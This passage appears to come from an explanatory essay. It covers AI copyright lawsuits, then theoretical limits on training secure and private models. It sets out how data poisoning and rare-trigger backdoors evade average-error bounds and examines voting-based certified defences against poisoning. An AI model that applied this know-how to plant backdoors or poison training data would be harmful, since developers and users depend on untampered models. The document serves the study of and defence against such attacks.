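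The same court ruled against Suno, an AI music company, in 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version of a work. They also applied American fair use law to training done in the United States and found against Suno, which had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs. An English court had taken the opposite view of memorisation in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

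These legal questions are still unsettled. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists that case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. In *Kadrey*, the authors wanted an appeals court to decide whether downloading from a pirate library can be fair use because of the later training. Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Chhabria made them wait until the issue could be appealed along with other cases in a "tidy package". The remaining dispute is over whether Meta illegally distributed books to others while downloading them. Meta argues that uploading is part of how BitTorrent file-sharing works, but Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, notes that a Meta engineer wrote a script to limit it.

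The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the data owner. In September 2026, it rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on summaries from its competitor Thomson Reuters, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). But the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Ross had also built a direct substitute for the product it copied, which a general chatbot usually isn't. Owners keep suing, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright cases in that month.

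### What an owner can still withhold

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. More than 91% of the eligible authors and publishers claimed their share, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The amount reflects what a jury might have awarded for piracy, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions, rather than what each book added to Claude. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but not the models. Authors whose books lacked a timely US copyright registration got nothing.

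Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer can buy one copy of a book, scan it and train on it. Refusing to license a book for training therefore gives its author little control, unless the book isn't on sale. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* notes that the authors suing Meta failed to show a viable market for training licences, so they couldn't count lost licence fees as harm.

One author's refusal has little effect on a developer. Anthropic set out to collect "all the books in the world", according to Alsup's order (quoted in IPWatchdog, 2025), and a collection that size is worth nearly as much with one book missing. The owner of a single web page has even less bargaining power. If a developer paid $1.5 billion for the 9.7 billion documents left after filtering for Olmo 3, the payment would be about 15 cents per document, and it would hardly be worth the developer's time to negotiate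 over any of them.

Owners are in a stronger position when they can withhold a lot of material at once. GEMA represents around 100,000 members and has offered AI companies a collective licence since September 2024, though it says OpenAI was generally unwilling to take that or any other licence. A large publisher can also sell things that old copies don't provide, such as future articles, a well-organised archive or an agreement not to sue. In 2024, Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for steady access to new posts, in a deal that didn't include the people who wrote them.

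The runner in the race report has no copyright to bargain with, because someone else wrote it. The author owns the text but can't recall the copies in Common Crawl's archives. The club could put next season's reports behind a members' login, but this would keep out most people who might enjoy reading them as well as most crawlers.

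## The mathematical argument that large models cannot be both accurate and secure

Private training left VaultGemma without most of its general knowledge, and exact file checks would have removed two thirds of the pictures from one image dataset. Better engineering might reduce such losses, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that it can't eliminate them, because training a large model with strong security always sacrifices a good deal of accuracy.

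### From web text to an average

The argument rests on three features of large models. Their training data come mostly from users whom nobody has verified. They have a huge number of parameters, partly because, as Feldman argued, accurate models have to memorise rare examples. And honest users differ so widely that writing style alone often identifies an author.

The evidence for needing so many parameters is mixed. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that conversation needs 10<sup>13</sup> parameters, by assuming that it uses 1% of the 10<sup>15</sup> synapses Alan Turing estimated are in the brain. Kimi's K3 converses well and has only 2.8 trillion parameters, so their estimate was probably too high. But developers still get better results from larger models.

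A large number of parameters also makes users look more different than they are. If a user supplies *m* examples to a model with *d* parameters, the average gradient of those examples typically differs from the user's true average by about σ√(*d*/*m*), where σ is the spread in each parameter. With 100 examples and a trillion parameters, the difference is about 100,000σ, even if every user has the same writing habits.

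Each training update moves the model's parameters along an average of gradients, so anyone who can shift that average can steer the model. Computing an average is also a simple learning problem, because the point with the smallest total squared distance to the users' vectors (lists of numbers) is exactly their average. A method that could solve every learning problem securely could therefore compute an average securely. If secure averaging is impossible, no such method can exist.

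### How one malicious user in ten shifts an average

Suppose ten users each send a number between 0 and 18. The developer knows that one of them is malicious, but not which one. Nine send 0 and one sends 18.

If the user who sent 18 is malicious, the honest average is 0. If that user is honest and one of the other nine is malicious, the honest average is 18/9 = 2. The developer receives the same ten numbers either way, so no method can distinguish the two cases. The safest answer is 1, which is wrong by 1 in both cases, because any other answer is further off in one of them.

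A server can resist extreme updates by using the median, which here is 0. That is correct if the participant who sent the 18 is malicious but off by 2 if they are honest, because the median ignores the unusual value either way.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues extend this to vectors. Let *N* be the number of users and *f* the number who are malicious, with *f* less than half of *N*. Let Δ be the greatest length a user's vector can have, *x̂* the method's estimate, and *x̄*<sub>H</sub> the true average of the honest users' vectors. For any method, there is some case in which:

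‖*x̂* − *x̄*<sub>H</sub>‖ ≥ Δ × *f*/(*N* − *f*)

In the example, Δ, measured from the midpoint of the range, is 9 and *f*/(*N* − *f*) is 1/9, which gives the error of 1.

They illustrate the bound with a model of 10<sup>12</sup> parameters in which one user in a thousand is malicious. If Δ is about √*d*, or a million, no method can guarantee a squared error below about a million. This corresponds to a distance of 1,000, which is only 0.1% of Δ. The ratio *f*/(*N* − *f*) would be the same for a model with one parameter.

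An error of 0.1% of Δ can still matter. When honest users disagree, their gradients largely cancel out, so their average may be much shorter than Δ. A small error introduced by attackers could then outweigh it.

The problem disappears if the honest users agree. If nine honest users all send zero, the median is right whatever the tenth user sends. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers proved a similar result for training when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same source. The argument therefore depends more on disagreement among honest users than on the size of the model.

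### The cost of a private average

The second bound applies to averages with differential privacy, the kind of guarantee VaultGemma has, but with each user as the privacy unit. Here *x̄* is the average of all *N* users' vectors, *c* is a fixed constant, and *s*(ε, δ) is a positive factor that never grows as the guarantee becomes looser. For any private method, some set of vectors gives:

average of ‖*x̂* − *x̄*‖² ≥ *c* × *s*(ε, δ) × *d*Δ² / (*N*² (log 2*d*)⁴)

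El-Mhamdi and colleagues again take Δ to be about √*d*. Without the constant, the privacy factor and the logarithm, the bound is *d*²/*N*². They conclude that a model that is both accurate and private needs far more users than parameters, which is impossible with trillions of parameters.

That conclusion also depends on measuring the error in absolute terms. As a share of Δ², the bound is *d*/*N*², which is small once *N* is well above √*d*, rather than *d*. For a trillion parameters, √*d* is a million, and the logarithmic term divides the bound by a further 640,000 or so. As with poisoning, though, an error that is small compared with Δ may be large compared with the average.

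VaultGemma needed such large batches because of the same ratio, √*d*/*N*, with the batch size in place of *N*. Google made private training workable for a model with a billion parameters, though the privacy guarantee applied to each sequence rather than each user.

The error that privacy protection adds may also grow more slowly than the number of parameters, *d*. In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied convex problems, in which any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. They proved that if the gradients lie almost entirely in *k* directions, the error depends on √*k* instead of √*d*. They then measured the gradients of language models during fine-tuning and found that a few directions accounted for most of them.

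This may explain why private fine-tuning has often worked well, with models at ε between 2 and 6 coming close to the accuracy of ordinary ones. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, where a model must learn a vast number of unrelated facts. VaultGemma lost much more accuracy from private pretraining.

### What the theorems leave unproved

Both bounds are theorems about averages, and applying them to language models takes several further steps that are not theorems.

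The poisoning bound assumes that a malicious user can send any vector, whereas someone who plants web pages can only supply text, from which the developer computes the gradient. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can turn any false gradient into an equally harmful poisoned dataset, but only for a type of federated learning in which each user gets a personalised model. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues note, the proof also assumes convexity, which holds for simple methods such as logistic regression but not for language models. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) reports successful attacks of this kind on non-convex models, which makes a link between false gradients and poisoned data more plausible for language models but does not prove it.

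A developer also wants a useful model, not an accurate average of gradients. Two models with very different parameters can give the same answers, so a large error in the parameters need not cause a large error in the answers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves point out that honest people write hate speech and misinformation, so a perfect average of honest users might not be what anyone wants.

The theorems describe the worst case. Every method does badly on some dataset, but a given developer may never collect such a dataset. The proof of the poisoning bound requires as many honest users as attackers, with data at the opposite extreme from everyone else's, and an attacker can't choose what honest people write. A developer who curates data can reduce *f* by dropping unreliable sources and reduce Δ by clipping gradients.

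Curation has its own drawback, because it removes variety. A few hundred genuine pages about a rare disease may look much like a few hundred planted ones, and a filter strict enough to exclude the planted pages may also exclude the genuine ones.

Later research has produced more realistic bounds. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, called the earlier lower bounds for differing users "essentially vacuous" and far from what experiments showed. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on the impossibility argument. They describe disagreement with two numbers. *G* measures how much honest users' gradients differ even when the overall gradient is zero, and *B* measures how fast the differences grow as the overall gradient gets longer. If μ is the minimum curvature of the loss, any method can end up with an excess loss of at least:

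*G*²/(8μ) × *f*/(*N* − (2 + *B*²)*f*)

This applies when the share of malicious users, *f*/*N*, is below 1/(2 + *B*²). At or above that limit, no method can guarantee anything. The limit is half the users when *B* is 0 and falls to a sixth when *B* is 2.

Strong disagreement among honest users makes training break down with fewer attackers than researchers had thought. Below that number of attackers, the damage depends on how much honest users actually differ, and a method from Allouah and colleagues matches the bound up to a constant factor. In one experiment, robust training succeeded even though three of ten participants were malicious and each honest participant had a single, different data point, a result the older theory couldn't explain. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) found that such methods are also optimal against poisoned data when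 the attacker wants to do general damage, but it did not settle whether they are optimal against targeted attacks.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for a moratorium on rushed deployment of large models. Their theorems are good evidence that no training method can guarantee high accuracy for every possible mixture of honest and malicious users. The theorems don't show how insecure or inaccurate any particular language model must be, so the case for a moratorium needs other evidence.

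### A limit on average error

An older theorem gives the same ratio for a program that learns to sort things into two classes. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary replace a share β of the training examples with anything at all. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below:

β/(1 − β)

With β at 1%, the limit is about 1.01%, and with β at 10%, it is 11.1%.

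The proof, as restated in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), needs only two kinds of example. Suppose a spam filter learns from 1,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious. Lottery notices make up a ninth of real mail, so 100 of the 900 honest emails are lottery notices, all labelled as spam. The attacker's 100 emails are also lottery notices, but they are labelled as wanted mail.

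The filter now has 100 lottery notices with each label. It would have received the same data if these notices were wanted mail and the attacker had labelled the fakes as spam. Whichever label it gives them, it will misclassify a ninth of all mail in one of the two cases.

The filter would do better to toss a coin for each lottery notice. It would then be wrong about half of them, or 5.6% of all mail, in either case. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that in general a learner can get arbitrarily close to this halved limit with a reasonable amount of data. The original limit therefore applies only to programs that always give the same answer to the same input. It also depends on one input appearing many times, as the lottery notice does. Without such inputs, even these programs can come close to half the original limit.

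These results limit the average error over ordinary inputs, so they don't limit the error on a rare trigger. A backdoor that always works, but whose trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, adds only one in a billion to the average error. Kearns and Li note that a learner can "ignore" extremely unlikely examples for this reason. That makes sense for a spam filter's overall accuracy, but the person who planted a backdoor decides when to use the trigger.

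In the 250-document experiment, the backdoor worked in the largest model even though planted text was only 0.00016% of its training data. With β at that level, the theorem only rules out an average error below about 0.00016%, which is no practical obstacle to accuracy.

### An attacker who knows the question

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, analysed an attacker who knows which input the model will face, such as a loan applicant who wants one application approved. If the attacker can replace a share η of the training data, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to:

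*V* × η

*V* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the learner's possible rules are. It is the largest number of inputs to which those rules can give every possible combination of labels.

To see why flexibility helps the attacker, suppose a dataset has a million examples spread evenly over 1,000 unrelated questions, so that each question has about 1,000 examples. An attacker who can change 0.1% of the dataset can replace everything about one question. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar setup, with coins in place of questions, for data in which even the best rule makes mistakes. The unavoidable extra error is then roughly √(*V*η), and a learner needs some randomness to achieve it. An attacker can make a learner without randomness fail almost every time, even with a small η.

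These theorems fit the backdoor experiments much better than the limits on average error do. They cover only yes-or-no classification, but a language model also answers a vast number of loosely related questions, many of which have few relevant documents in the dataset.

### A vote among separately trained models

It may be possible to prove that a particular answer is safe, even if no method can protect every answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by splitting the data into shards and having the models trained on them vote, much as SISA does for unlearning. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models, each on a separate group of examples. The method assigns each example to a group by its content alone, so planting one example can't move any others to a different group.

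Adding or removing an example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore certain to survive this many additions and removals, rounded down:

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

A vote of 800 to 200 withstands about 300 added or removed examples (299 if a tie would go to the runner-up). Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, which could affect two groups, so the same vote withstands about 150 altered examples. The guarantee holds whatever the examples contain, and nobody has to find the bad ones.

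The method also protects against backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained without the planted data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. So an answer that wins by 800 votes to 200 would be safe from 250 planted documents.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photos of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half the test pictures are still certain to get the right label.

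| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photos | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photos | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photos | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A model can learn digits well enough to vote from 20 examples, but that is too few for photos. Using more models made the guarantee for photos worse, because each model learned so little that the votes were spread across different answers.

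Security reduces accuracy much less if the developer trusts most of the data. When only the labels were suspect, Levine and Feizi could let the models share what they had learned from all the unlabelled photos. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89.0% accurate and withstood 392 false labels.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poisoned data any learner can withstand. If the conjecture is true, this kind of voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns as efficiently as possible from its own data.

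This approach would be impractical for a large language model. Splitting DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens among 1,000 models would leave each with 33 billion. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, each model could have about 1.65 billion parameters, closer to VaultGemma's size than to DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models for every token of every answer.

Accuracy would fall even more on rare facts. If the date of an obscure treaty appears in ten documents, at most ten models can learn it from those documents, and the other 990 will outvote them. Better engineering could not fix this, because the guarantee works by preventing any ten documents from deciding an answer, whether they are true or planted.

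An answer can withstand at most half as many changes as there are models. Protecting against 25,000 planted documents would therefore take at least 50,000 models, each trained on about 660 million tokens.

### Certificates for generated text

Voting is also harder when the answer is a paragraph instead of a label, since separately trained models rarely write the same one. They could vote on one token at a time, but an attacker who changes an early token also changes the context for all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies two properties. The stricter one is that an attacker with a limited number of changes can't alter any token in a passage. The other is that the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. Beginning cleaning advice with "To" instead of "You" is harmless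 and violates only the first, while advice to mix bleach with ammonia could kill someone and is the kind of output the second is meant to rule out.

The largest experiment split 50,000 examples of requests to use software tools into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on each group. The copies then voted on which tool to call. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. The highest possible figure was 250, so the copies were almost unanimous. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this fine-tuning.

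The response time on one graphics processor rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running enough processors in parallel could bring it back down, but the extra processors would cost money. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times as fast, but lowered accuracy to 54% and weakened the guarantee to 163 examples.

The guarantees for ordinary text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 copies of each of three small models, fine-tuned on human preference ratings. With the best voting scheme, an attacker who changed one rating could not alter roughly the first eight tokens of an average answer. Against nine changed ratings, the guarantee covered only about one token. Guarantees against a specific harmful answer still covered eight or nine tokens against nine changes with the basic method, and more than 20 when the attacker also had to succeed across many prompts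 at once.

Voting did better in practice than the guarantees suggest. When the researchers manipulated 10% of the ratings, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against the vote. An attacker may need many bad examples to change even one model, whereas the guarantees assume one example is enough.

No published certificate appears to cover the pretraining of a large language model. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security, still lists preventing poisoning in such systems as an open problem. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. All 500 copies in the tool experiment started from the same pretrained model, so if that model had a backdoor, every copy could inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer.
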